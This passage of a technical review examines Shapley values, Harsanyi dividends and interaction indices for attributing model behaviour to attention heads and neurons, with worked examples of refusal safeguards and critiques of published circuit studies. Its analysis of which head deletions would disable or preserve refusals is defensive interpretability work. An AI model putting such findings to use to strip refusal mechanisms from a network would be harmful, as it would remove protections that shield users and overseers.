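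The basic group score is the Harsanyi dividend, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in the 1950s in work on bargaining. It measures what a group S achieves beyond the dividends of all its smaller subgroups:

$$w(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The dividend of a pair is v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅). If either of two heads is enough for refusal, each head has a dividend of 1 and the pair has a dividend of −1, because the second head adds nothing to the first. If refusal needs both heads, each head has a dividend of 0 and the pair has a dividend of 1. Each head's Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases, so the dividends show a difference that the Shapley values miss.

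Adding up the dividends of all the groups inside S gives back v(S). *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves this for games whose players are parts of an input, such as the words in a sentence. The same algebra applies when the players are attention heads. Ren and colleagues also found that 10 to 100 groups were usually enough to approximate a network's output on every masked version of an input. Dividends would be practical for components if the same were true of them, but the evidence so far in this paper covers only inputs.

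The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the group's members:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{w(S)}{|S|}$$

The Shapley axioms require each group's dividend to be split equally among its members. When only one group has a nonzero dividend, its members are interchangeable and the other players contribute nothing, so the members must share the dividend equally. The same split holds in every game, because every game is a sum of such games and Shapley values add across games.

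The other scores are sums of the same dividends with different weights. A group's dividend counts towards i's contribution only when all the other members are on, which has probability t^(|S|−1) if each is on with probability t. Component i's curve from earlier is therefore

$$m_i(t) = \sum_{S \ni i} w(S)\, t^{|S|-1}$$

At t = 1/2, each member gets w(S)/2^(|S|−1) from each group S, and these shares add up to its Banzhaf value. At t = 1, each member gets the whole dividend, and the sum is its single-ablation effect. Once the dividends are added up, the total doesn't show which groups they came from.

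### Stopping at pairs

The Shapley interaction index extends the Shapley value to pairs. It measures how much switching on B changes A's contribution, and averages this over coalitions of the other components:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[c_i(S \cup \{j\}) - c_i(S)\bigr]$$

where c_i(S) is component i's marginal contribution to the coalition S.

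The index gives every coalition size equal weight, as the Shapley value does. For a group T, it is the sum of w(S)/(|S| − |T| + 1) over all groups S that contain T. It keeps the zero, symmetry and addition rules, but its scores do not sum to the total. When either of two heads is enough, each head scores 1/2 and the pair scores −1, so the scores sum to 0 instead of 1.

Two later variants make the scores add up to the total again. The Shapley-Taylor index, from 2020, scores groups of up to d members. It leaves the dividends of groups smaller than d unchanged and divides the dividend of every group larger than d equally among its subgroups of size d. Faith-Shap, from 2023, finds the scores for groups of up to d members that best reproduce v over all coalitions, using a weighted least-squares fit that must be exact for the full and the empty coalition.

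The model that refuses when at least two of three heads are on shows how much the choice of variant matters. Here, neither variant scores groups larger than pairs.

| Score | Each head | Each pair | All three heads | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | not scored | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/3 | 0 | not scored | 1 |

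Shapley-Taylor scores imply that only pairs matter, while Faith-Shap scores imply that the heads don't interact. The Shapley interaction index of each pair is also zero, because A and B are both needed when C is off but can replace each other when C is on, and the two effects cancel. Pair scores therefore have the same averaging problem as single scores. Only the full set of dividends describes the model correctly.

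That full set is too large to compute for large networks. Even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million groups of four. Noise also grows with group size, because the dividend of k components combines 2^k measurements. If these have independent errors of equal size, the dividend's error is 2^(k/2) times that of a single measurement, or 16 times for a group of eight.

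*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing every group by assuming that few interactions matter and that a large group matters only if its subgroups do too. An earlier method, SPEX, used only the first assumption and took about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five among 100 input features. ProxySPEX takes about a tenth as many. The second assumption held well for words and image patches, where over 80% of the expected subgroups were also among the strongest interactions. That result doesn't show whether the assumption holds for a safeguard inside a network. If refusal needs ten particular heads, only one random coalition in 1,024 contains them all, so the model would hardly ever refuse when coalitions are sampled this way.

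### Counting from the intact network

Dividends start from a network with everything off, which is an awkward place to start when the plan is to remove a few heads from a working model. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, start from the other end. They write the damage from removing a set R as the sum of the single-ablation effects plus one interaction term for every larger group inside R. These terms are the dividends of the mirrored game v* defined earlier:

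$$v(N) - v(N \setminus R) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq R} w^*(T)$$

That takes eight measurements for a set of three heads, however many heads the model has. Ordinary dividends would require every group that contains any of the three.

The interaction terms can be large. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed heads in GPT-2 small by replacing their outputs with those from prompts with no repeated name, then measured the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Removing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered this difference by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. This is because removing the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed. The interaction between the two groups is therefore −2.52, which cannot be worked out from any ranking of single heads.

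The sign of a pair's interaction depends on the starting point:

| Pair interaction | Either head suffices | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Switching heads on, from the empty network | −1 | 1 |
| Removing heads, from the intact network | 1 | −1 |

Removing duplicates together does more damage than the total from removing each one alone, while removing interdependent heads together does less. Researchers use "synergy" for both cases, so the word can mean opposite things.

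*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) has this problem. It reports that when groups of three features were ablated in a model of gene activity, the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the single effects in 94.1% of 5,000 cases and larger in only 0.14%. The study concludes that the model is highly redundant and has no higher-order gates that need several features at once. But removing any one input to such a gate switches it off, and removing the others adds nothing, so the joint effect of ablating three inputs would be a third of the sum. The results fit gates or chains of dependent features, and they are evidence against simple backups, because removing backups together does more damage than the sum of removing each one alone.

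### Coalitions of neurons

The same reversal affects Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues (2025), in *Hedonic Neurons*, who looked for cooperating neurons in three language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had fine-tuned the models to score how well documents match search queries. Ablating a neuron meant restoring its weights from before the fine-tuning. With ℓ for the intact model's output and subscripts for the ablated neurons, their score for a pair is

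$$\phi_{ij} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell_{-\{i,j\}} - \ell_{-i} - \ell_{-j} + \ell\bigr]$$

They call positive values synergy and negative values redundancy. For two perfect duplicates, the bracket is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the score is +1. For two neurons that are both necessary, the score is −1. The labels are therefore reversed if the question is whether neurons need each other.

A second difficulty is that the printed formula should give zero for every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues calculate ℓ by applying a linear readout directly after the layer under study. Each neuron in that layer adds its own term to the layer's output, so the readout is also a sum with one term per neuron, and no two neurons can interact. Nonzero scores must come from some step that the formula omits, perhaps the normalisation that usually precedes a model's final readout.

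An algorithm from the theory of hedonic games, in which players have preferences about which group to join, then sorts the neurons into groups. It treats each neuron as a player that prefers groups containing its three highest-scoring partners, and looks for a division in which few sets of neurons would all prefer to form a new group.

Ablating the resulting groups tests their importance directly, whatever the scores measure. Ablating one group lowered a standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.14 to 0.17 on new queries. Ablating groups of neurons that were merely active together lowered it by 0.03 to 0.04, and ablating random groups lowered it by at most 0.02. So the method finds groups that matter. But the baselines don't include groups of the neurons with the largest single effects, so the experiment doesn't show that pair scores find anything that single scores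 would miss.

### Dividends among attention heads

*Cooperative or Competitive?* (Qu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calculates full Harsanyi dividends in Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen2.5 models. To make this feasible, it treats heads that share keys and values as one player, which gives eight players and 256 coalitions per layer. It switches a player off by making the player's attention almost uniform, so that the player copies an average over all tokens instead of selecting some. The value function is the log-odds of the correct answer.

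In each layer, a few groups had large positive dividends, most had dividends close to zero and some had negative ones. Qu and colleagues read negative dividends as competition, but duplicate heads have them too, so a negative dividend alone doesn't show that heads compete. Heads compete only if adding one to the other lowers v. The dividends also don't cover groups that span layers, because the players in each game all come from one layer.

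They then used the dividends to choose which attention heads to change. In each layer, they left the group of heads with the largest dividend unchanged. In the other heads, they reduced the attention to any token that received more than a tenth of it on average, and spread the difference over the remaining tokens. Average accuracy on eight text classification tasks rose from 66.49% to 77.02% for Llama and from 74.83% to 80.28% for the largest Qwen model. One task, on which accuracy rose from 11.6% to 43.8%, accounts for 4 of the 10.5 points Llama gained.

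Adjusting every head instead made the models worse than no change, so sparing some heads clearly matters. It is less clear that the dividends identify the right heads to spare, because the main experiments don't compare those heads with a random group of the same size. Qu and colleagues also report that the sum of the dividends rose sharply after the adjustment, and take this as a sign of more cooperation. But unscaled dividends, excluding the empty group's, always add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the sum can rise because single heads do better, without any change in how they cooperate.

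### A game without ablation

The entropy-based scores mentioned earlier come from a framework that describes heads as agents minimising a quantity called free energy. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) simplifies this quantity until the value of a coalition C is the joint entropy H(C) of its heads' attention patterns. A head's pattern is the list of tokens it attends to most, measured on 500 school mathematics problems.

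Bouchaffra defines dividends by the same formula as Harsanyi. With E(C) = H(C), a pair's dividend is

$$\Delta(\{i,j\}) = H_{ij} - H_i - H_j = -I(i;j)$$

where I is the mutual information, or how much one head's pattern reveals about the other's. It is never negative, so the dividend can't be positive. Bouchaffra instead prints H_i + H_j − H_ij, which is +I. The error can be traced to the appendix, where the derivation reaches −H(C) plus a constant for each head, and the next line drops the minus sign. Using −H would make the pair formula right, but it would also reverse the sign of the entropy in the single-head terms. The published head score mixes the two:

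$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{j \neq i} I(i;j)$$

If the value function is the entropy H throughout, the plus sign in the published formula would be a minus. Two heads with identical patterns and an entropy of 6 each also have a joint entropy of 6, so their Shapley values should be 3 each. The published formula gives them 9 each, for a total of 18, but gives two independent heads with the same entropies only 6 each. Pruning the lowest-scoring heads would therefore keep the duplicates and delete the independent heads.

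Another problem is that the dividends measured in BERT's first layer reflect the number of examples. Almost every pair of heads there has a dividend of about 6.215, which Bouchaffra takes as evidence of uniform redundancy. But 6.215 is ln 500, the highest entropy that 500 examples can produce. If a head's pattern is different on every example, its measured entropy is ln 500. The joint entropy of two such heads can't be any higher, so their measured mutual information is also ln 500, even if the heads are unrelated.

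Even with these errors corrected, the scores couldn't show what a head causes, because they are computed without ablating anything. A head can have highly varied attention and an output that later layers don't use, and two heads with identical attention can copy different information. The only causal evidence is the pruning test. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of GPT-2's heads raised perplexity from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random heads, though random pruning sometimes did better when 12% or fewer of the heads were removed. The scores are therefore somewhat useful for compressing this model, but the test doesn't show whether heads cooperate.

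### Choosing what to keep and what to remove

Scores for groups matter most when someone has to choose a set of components. Suppose head A has an exact duplicate, A′, and v is 0.8 if at least one of them is on, plus 0.3 if head B is on. The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 0.4 for A, 0.4 for A′ and 0.3 for B.

| Pair | Sum of Shapley values | v with only this pair on | Drop in v when this pair is removed |
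|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A and B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| A′ and B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

A and A′ have the two highest scores, and they are the right pair to remove. But if only two components can be kept, A and B are a better choice, because A′ duplicates A, while A and B together reproduce everything the full model does.

Better single scores wouldn't solve this. B is the most damaging single deletion, since removing A or A′ alone does nothing, but the most damaging pair is A and A′, which doesn't include B. So no ranking of single components can give the most damaging deletion at every size. The dividends can give it because they include −0.8 for the duplicates as a pair. The dividends within A and B sum to 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, and those within A and A′ sum to 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.8.

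Researchers often build circuits by taking the top of a ranking. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), for example, takes the n edges with the largest estimated effects, positive or negative. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) warns that such rankings ignore interactions and are likely to give suboptimal circuits. Errors in the estimates also matter when they move a component across the cut-off. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports a GPT-2 head that ranks 7th by measured effect but 27th by a gradient estimate, so a circuit of the top 20 estimated heads leaves it out.

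In safety work, then, one test can't validate a circuit for both purposes. An auditor who finds that A and B alone reproduce all of a model's refusals might conclude that deleting both heads would end the refusals, but A′ would preserve most of them. Deleting A and A′ does the most damage, but a description of the safeguard that names only those two heads omits B's share.

Butler and colleagues tested whether interactions help in choosing which heads to keep. They used Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions about US history and pruned heads in three layers at a time, from the start, middle or end of the network. A coalition's value was the model's accuracy with the other heads in those layers set to zero. They used ProxySPEX to fit decision trees to the results for sampled coalitions, extract the strongest interactions and search for the best set to keep. They mainly compared it with the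 LASSO, a linear regression that gives each head one score, with a penalty that sets many scores to zero. Without the penalty, and with uniformly random coalitions, the regression would give Banzhaf values, so the test is close to a comparison of Banzhaf scores with and without interactions.

Pruning with the sets of heads that ProxySPEX chose gave higher accuracy on new questions than pruning with the LASSO's sets, at all three pruning levels and in all three parts of the network. It also gave higher accuracy than the best of 5,000 random sets. In deeper layers, interactions between heads, especially those within a layer, accounted for more of the variation in accuracy. The pruning results are the most direct evidence that group scores improve a decision about heads, though they cover only one model and one school subject.

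### Circuits from averages over sets

Few circuit discovery methods use Shapley or Banzhaf values, and those that come close don't use them to choose whole circuits. *Circuit Fingerprints* scores edges using the geometry of the model's activations. It uses Shapley values only to weight an edge's scores through a head's query, key and value when combining them.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, average over sets of heads. In the sampled version of their score, they remove random sets of each size and subtract the average damage from sets without head i from the average damage from sets with it. If they include every size from 1 to n − 1 equally, and let all the remaining heads respond normally, the result is

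$$\text{score}_i = \frac{n}{n-1}\left[\phi_i - \frac{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}{n}\right]$$

This method ranks heads exactly as the Shapley value does. In the example with A, A′ and B, the scores are 0.05, 0.05 and −0.1. The method can also hold some later heads at their original values so that they can't compensate for the removal, but then the equality with the Shapley value no longer holds.

Sampling takes too long for large models, so the main method, JuntaLearner, learns which sets of heads to try. It gives each head an adjustable chance of selection and raises that chance for heads in sets whose removal does a lot of damage. The sets start large and shrink during training. The table shows average results for fifteen model-task combinations, with more weight on small circuits. A removal score of 1 means that deleting the circuit does as much damage as deleting all the heads. A keeping score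 of 1 means that the circuit alone performs like the full model. The last column subtracts the damage that the deletion does to other tasks.

| Ranking | Removal | Keeping | Removal minus side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best setting for each task and goal | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Single-ablation effects | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
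| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

Training on sets gave better results than training the same method on single heads. But with one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely ahead of plain single-ablation effects. Its lead is larger in the first row partly because the setting was chosen using the same score that the table reports. JuntaLearner does save time on the largest model, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97.

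MAttr learns its ranking by ablating everything outside the circuit, so it trains for keeping, while JuntaLearner trains for removal. MAttr did better than JuntaLearner's single setting at keeping in eight of the fifteen cases and worse at removal in twelve, as the three-head example predicts. The researchers also conclude that recovering a behaviour and selectively disabling it may need different circuits.

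Choosing between finished circuits by score can also go wrong. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. Each circuit was scored by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's while the rest of the model carried signals from other prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score gave the full model's answer less often on new prompts.

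Some of these reversals are expected because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals. The rate of reversals also depends on the replacement values. For circuits made by editing a known circuit for comparing years, it rose from 4.4% with signals from other prompts to 53.4% with zeros. Geng and colleagues then selected 100 persistent reversals and corrected the preference in 96 by restoring some of the full model's original signals. A search over every possible group would still need a measure to choose the best one, and with zeros as replacements, this measure would have done no better than chance on that task.

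## What does a negative score mean?

A negative Shapley or Banzhaf value means only that a component lowers v on average over the coalitions and prompts used to compute the score. This is a different claim from saying that deleting the component from the intact network would raise v, or that the component's function is to oppose the behaviour. All three claims can be true of the same component, but none implies another.

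Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, illustrate the usual reading of a negative score with an orchestra. They expect unprofessional players who introduce errors to have negative Shapley values, because removing them improves the performance. This is right if a player makes the same errors whoever else is on stage, but it can be wrong if the player's effect depends on the others.

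### A low score for a head the model needs

Suppose v is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, and only two heads, D and L, affect v. The model refuses every prompt when both heads are off, none when only D is on, half when only L is on, and every prompt when both are on.

| Head | Contribution when the other is off | Contribution when the other is on | Shapley and Banzhaf value | Effect of removing it from the intact model |
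|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | refusals fall from 100% to 50% |
| L | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | refusals fall from 100% to 0% |

D's score is negative because D does a lot of harm when L is off. In the intact model, L is on and D is responsible for half the refusals, so an engineer who deleted D to strengthen the safeguard would instead halve the number of refusals. At keep probability t, D's expected contribution is 1.5t − 1, which is negative below t = 2/3 and positive above it.

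The gap can be much larger in a bigger network. Suppose that switching on a certain head lowers v from 1 to 0 in every coalition except the one containing all the other heads, where it raises v from 0 to 1. That last contribution has a weight of 1/n in the Shapley value, and the rest have a combined weight of (n − 1)/n, so

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} - \frac{n-1}{n} = -\frac{n-2}{n}$$

With 144 heads, the score is −0.986, close to the minimum of −1, yet deleting this head from the intact model would eliminate the behaviour completely. A trained network is unlikely to look like this, but the example shows that even a score near the minimum doesn't guarantee that deletion is safe.

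A negative score guarantees that the component lowers v in at least one coalition, but doesn't show which one. If the component never raises v in any coalition, deleting it can't lower v, but checking this takes far more measurements than deleting the component once and measuring v. Ghorbani and Zou made a face classifier fairer by removing filters with negative scores, and their evidence that this worked was the accuracy they measured afterwards.

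### Heads that suppress an answer

An attention head can lower an answer's logit and still make the model better. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head like this in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

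To measure how much of the head's effect comes from copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues ablated everything else the head does. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text. Copy suppression lowers the model's average prediction error on that text because models often assign too high a probability to a recent word appearing again.

In sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, other heads copy "Anna" to the output, and the suppressing head then lowers the logit of "Anna", the right answer. The same mechanism therefore helps when v measures predictions in general but hurts when v measures the logit of the right name. McDougall and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier studies of narrow tasks kept finding heads that seemed to favour wrong answers.

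The harm also depends on which other heads are on. If the heads that copy "Anna" are off, this head has nothing to suppress. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main copying heads, later heads partly made up for the loss, and 39% of that compensation came from this head and a similar one. A Shapley value would average over many coalitions in which the copying heads are off, so it would probably understate how much this head suppresses the right name in the intact model.

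Suppressing the wrong name, however, helps with these sentences. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) found such a head in trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models. It lowers the logit of the name mentioned twice, which is the wrong answer, and so supports the right one. Saying that a component "opposes" is therefore incomplete without saying what it opposes and how v counts it.

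### When help and harm cancel

A component with large effects can also score zero. Suppose heads A and B write equal and opposite signals, and the model gives a harmful answer whenever their sum isn't zero. Let v be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Then v is 1 if exactly one head is on, and 0 if both or neither are.

Each head adds 1 when the other is off and −1 when the other is on, so its Shapley and Banzhaf values are both zero. But pruning only one head from the intact model turns it from safe to harmful. An auditor who ignored components with zero scores would ignore both heads. The earlier three-head game, in which every score was zero, works similarly.

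Effects can cancel across prompts as well as across coalitions. A head might make a model refuse five harmful prompts it would otherwise answer, and answer five others it would otherwise refuse, regardless of which other components are on. Its Shapley value, Banzhaf value and single-ablation effect on the refusal rate would all be zero. If the five prompts it causes the model to answer are the most dangerous ones, a safety team looking only at the average would miss that harm.

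Anyone who estimates scores by sampling can already detect this, because they compute the individual contributions before averaging them. They can report the spread of the contributions or the average of their absolute values. In the earlier example, that average is 1 for A and B, and 0.75 for D. It has to be compared with what noise alone would produce, because random errors don't cancel once their signs are removed, so even a component with no effect gets a positive number.

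### Absolute values and clipping

Taking the absolute value after averaging doesn't undo cancellation, because a score that averaged to zero stays zero. It also discards the sign of nonzero scores. D and L score −0.25 and 0.25, so a ranking by absolute value ties them, and someone looking for harmful heads can't tell which to examine first.

Clipping negative scores to zero, as the safety score Ships does, makes a harmful component look the same as an idle one. In the example, D would seem to play no part in refusal, though half the refusals depend on it. Both clipping and taking absolute values also break the sum rule. The scores of D and L correctly add up to zero, because the model refuses every prompt whether both heads are on or both are off. The clipped scores add up to 0.25 and the absolute ones to 0.5.

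Which components to keep depends on the purpose of the circuit. *MIB* uses one measure for finding the components that help a model perform a task, and another for finding every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. On the scale behind both measures, 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the full model. The first measure averages a circuit's result over many circuit sizes, and higher is better. The second averages the result's distance from 1, and lower is better, so a circuit that does the task better than the full model scores worse than one that matches it.

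Circuits chosen for performance can greatly exaggerate a behaviour. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, report an average of 5.6 for the language model Gemma 2 on the name-completion task when they added the edges with the highest signed scores to the circuit first. These circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the full model does, because they left out edges that work against that name. Someone who built a refusal circuit this way could conclude that the model refuses much more firmly than it does.

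When a circuit is meant to match the model, the standard procedure is to rank edges by absolute score. Nikankin and colleagues found that this can select too many negative edges. They tried filling a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores, then ranking the remaining edges by absolute score. In validation tests, this improved the match in three of six combinations of model and task and worsened it in the other three. Neither ranking seems to give the right balance in general.

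The sign of a score can change with the data sample. Nikankin and colleagues recomputed gradient-based edge scores, which are not Shapley values, on ten random resamples of the data. In GPT-2 small on the name task, 9.1% of edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others, and in Qwen2.5 on multiple-choice questions 6.5% did. Keeping only edges with a consistent sign improved performance in all six validation tests but worsened the match to the full model in four, perhaps because some edges with unstable signs still affect the output. Sampling error can reverse the sign of any score close to zero, including a Shapley value.

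A sign can also describe a behaviour other than the one of interest. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, the SHAP values come from the separate classifier mentioned earlier. A positive value means that a head's attention pattern pushes the classifier towards predicting that a code model's output is correct. Zeroing a few of the heads with the most positive values raised the code model's accuracy, and so did zeroing a few with the most negative values. The largest gain on one task was 271 more correct predictions in a test of 2,000. If the sign indicated the effect of removing a head, one of the two interventions should have lowered accuracy.

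### Removing negative heads from a multilingual model

The most direct test of negative scores in a language model is *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022). Held and Yang asked whether attention heads specialised for some languages introduce noise in others. They took XLM-R, a multilingual model, fine-tuned it only on English examples, and calculated Shapley values for its 144 heads separately in each language. They used accuracy on 512 examples as the value function and turned heads off by setting their output to zero. They estimated the scores from random orderings of the heads and left out coalitions with fewer than half the heads on.

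They then removed every head whose score was negative with high confidence and left the other weights unchanged. The table shows the results for Chinese on two tasks. In the inference task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the tagging task, it labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The two comparison methods removed the same number of heads as the Shapley method.

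| Heads removed | Chinese inference accuracy (9 heads) | Chinese tagging accuracy (18 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.5% | 50.2% |
| random heads, average of 10 tries | 70.8% | 55.3% |
| heads with the smallest gradients | 77.2% | 48.9% |
| heads with negative Shapley values | 77.2% | 62.6% |

Removing the negative heads, with no other change to the model, improved accuracy on new examples. In the inference task, accuracy rose by an average of 1.59 percentage points across all 15 languages. In tagging, only six of 13 languages had any heads to remove, and accuracy rose in all six. The average gain in those six, excluding Chinese, was 1.6 points.

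The comparisons make the Chinese results less clear-cut. In the inference task, a gradient method matched the Shapley values exactly with about a hundredth of the computation, although it used the Shapley scores to set the number of heads to remove. In Chinese tagging, Held and Yang's own figures show that removing random heads raised accuracy by 5.1 points, which contradicts their statement that random pruning has no effect or does harm. Only 7.3 of the 12.4 points gained can be credited to choosing the heads by Shapley value instead of at random.

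The gradient method measures how sensitive the model's error is to each head, but not whether the head raises or lowers that error. Held and Yang argue that it can't separate harmful heads from helpful ones, since the error is sensitive to both. Pruning the heads with the smallest gradients removes those that do little and tends to leave the harmful ones in place. The average results over the 15 languages support this argument. The gradient method raised inference accuracy by about 0.4 points, roughly a quarter of the gain from Shapley values.

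This result is good evidence for the simple reading of a negative score, in one model. But the experiment deleted heads in whole groups, so it doesn't show that each deleted head was harmful by itself. A few very harmful heads could account for the gain, and some of the others may have been harmless or even slightly useful in the intact model.

### The same head with a different sign

One head in the sixth layer had a strongly negative score in 14 languages and a positive one in Swahili. The inference examples are translations of the same sentences, so the difference must come from the language, not the subject matter. In one Swahili example, the head connected the endings of two verb forms that both mean "I live". Held and Yang suggest that the head captures a pattern useful in Swahili and adds noise elsewhere. They also note that XLM-R was trained on less Swahili than any of the other languages,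 which could explain the difference instead.

The positive score didn't make the head important for Swahili. When Held and Yang used the English scores to remove heads, including this one by their account, Swahili accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 63.3%. The reverse problem occurred in tagging. No head had a negative score for English, so the English scores gave no reason to remove any, even though removing heads improved tagging in Chinese. Computing scores for a safeguard on English requests and assuming that the signs hold in other languages would be equally risky.

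Signs can also change during training. Early on, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters usually chooses the wrong name on the name-completion task and is right only 31.7% of the time. At this stage, when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's internal state at the second mention of the repeated name with random numbers, the logit difference in favour of the right name rose by 0.92. In the fully trained model, the same intervention lowered it by 4.13. Information that hurts performance early in training becomes essential later, so a team that monitors components during training would have to remeasure the signs for each new version.

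A score's sign also depends on the value that replaces the component's output. The earlier head adds 5 to a refusal logit on every prompt and 1 more if the prompt is harmful. On a harmless prompt its output is 5, so it scores 5 if the replacement is zero. It scores −0.5 if the replacement is 5.5, its average output over a dataset in which half the prompts are harmful. Both signs are correct, because the head pushes towards refusal on the harmless prompt, but less than it does on average.

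In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) used Held and Yang's method to find heads that handle particular points of English grammar. They treat the signs as meaningful but warn that setting a head's output to zero can do damage by itself, which would make the head look more useful than it is and could turn a slightly negative score positive. Their pruning tests removed only the highest-scoring heads, so the tests don't show whether the negative signs were correct.

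### A neuron that Space Invaders could do without

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) gives the clearest example of a highly scored component that a network doesn't need. The network played the arcade game Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. The network was small enough for the researchers to trace why an unneeded component scored highly.

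An evolutionary algorithm designed the network, choosing its 51 connections and their strengths. Of its 19 neurons, 12 received a compressed version of the last two frames of the game, and six represented the possible actions, including doing nothing. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. It played poorly, but it had clearly learned something, because its score dropped to between 129 and 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it noise or shuffled its connection strengths.

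They first removed each neuron and each connection individually, removing a neuron by cutting all its connections. For each removal they ran 512 trials of 16 games. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, once with the neurons as players and once with the connections. This required testing the network with about 70,000 different combinations of parts missing.

Removing neurons one at a time and computing their Shapley values gave conflicting results. Removing either of two input neurons hurt play the most, and removing most other neurons, including the no-action neuron, made almost no difference. But the no-action neuron had the highest Shapley value. The results also differed on which neurons were harmful. Removing either of two neurons alone improved play, but the only clearly negative Shapley value belonged to a third neuron, an input that feeds the no-action neuron.

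The connections explained this result. Removing the no-action neuron's connection to itself did the most damage of any single removal. This self-loop also had the highest Shapley value of any connection. Removing only the self-loop ruined the network's play, but removing the whole neuron, including the self-loop, did no harm.

The self-loop was inhibitory and kept the no-action neuron quiet, countering an input that strongly excited it. Removing only the self-loop let that input activate the neuron, so the network kept choosing to do nothing and became an easy target. The self-loop was unnecessary without that input. Deleting the neuron removed both the harmful input and the self-loop that protected against it.

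We can write this as a game with two players, the self-loop and the exciting input. Let v be 1 if the network plays normally and 0 if it freezes.

| Connections on | What happens | v |
|---|---|---|
| neither, as when the neuron is deleted | the no-action neuron can't take over | 1 |
| self-loop only | there is nothing to hold back | 1 |
| input only | the network freezes | 0 |
| both, as in the intact network | the self-loop holds back the input | 1 |

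The self-loop adds 0 when the input is off and 1 when it is on, so its Shapley value is +1/2. The input adds −1 when the self-loop is off and 0 when it is on, so its value is −1/2. Removing the self-loop from the intact network lowers v by 1. Removing the input leaves v unchanged despite the input's negative score, which agrees with what Fakhar and Hilgetag measured. Removing both also leaves v unchanged.

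When a second lesion undoes the damage from a first, as in the Sprague effect, neuroscientists call it a paradoxical lesion effect. Fakhar and Hilgetag looked for such pairs by estimating how much more two connections contribute together than separately. The self-loop and the exciting input had the strongest positive interaction. Their interaction is also positive in the two-player game, at 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 1.

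The game doesn't explain why the no-action neuron scored so highly. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the score to the neuron's self-loop. But when neurons are the players, switching off that neuron always removes both the self-loop and the input, which together are worth +1/2 − 1/2 = 0. Some of the neuron's score must therefore come from what it does when other neurons are missing, which the analysis of the two connections doesn't cover.

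### Did the single lesions mislead?

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that removing parts one at a time (single lesions) gives a biased picture. They report that single lesions missed both the most influential neuron and the connection that could do the most harm. They recommend using single lesions less to map which part does what and more to test a specific hypothesis, in combination with other methods.

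They also found that the single lesions that damaged play most tended to be those that most changed the correlations between neurons' activity. The Shapley values didn't follow this pattern. Fakhar and Hilgetag regard the agreement as false reassurance about the single lesions, but it is expected, because both measurements describe the same damaged network, whereas a Shapley value averages over thousands of others.

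Deleting the no-action neuron doesn't hurt play, as the single lesion correctly showed. The Shapley value would have been badly wrong if taken as a prediction of that deletion's effect. The lesion result misleads only those who infer that nothing inside the neuron matters, which is a claim about its separate connections.

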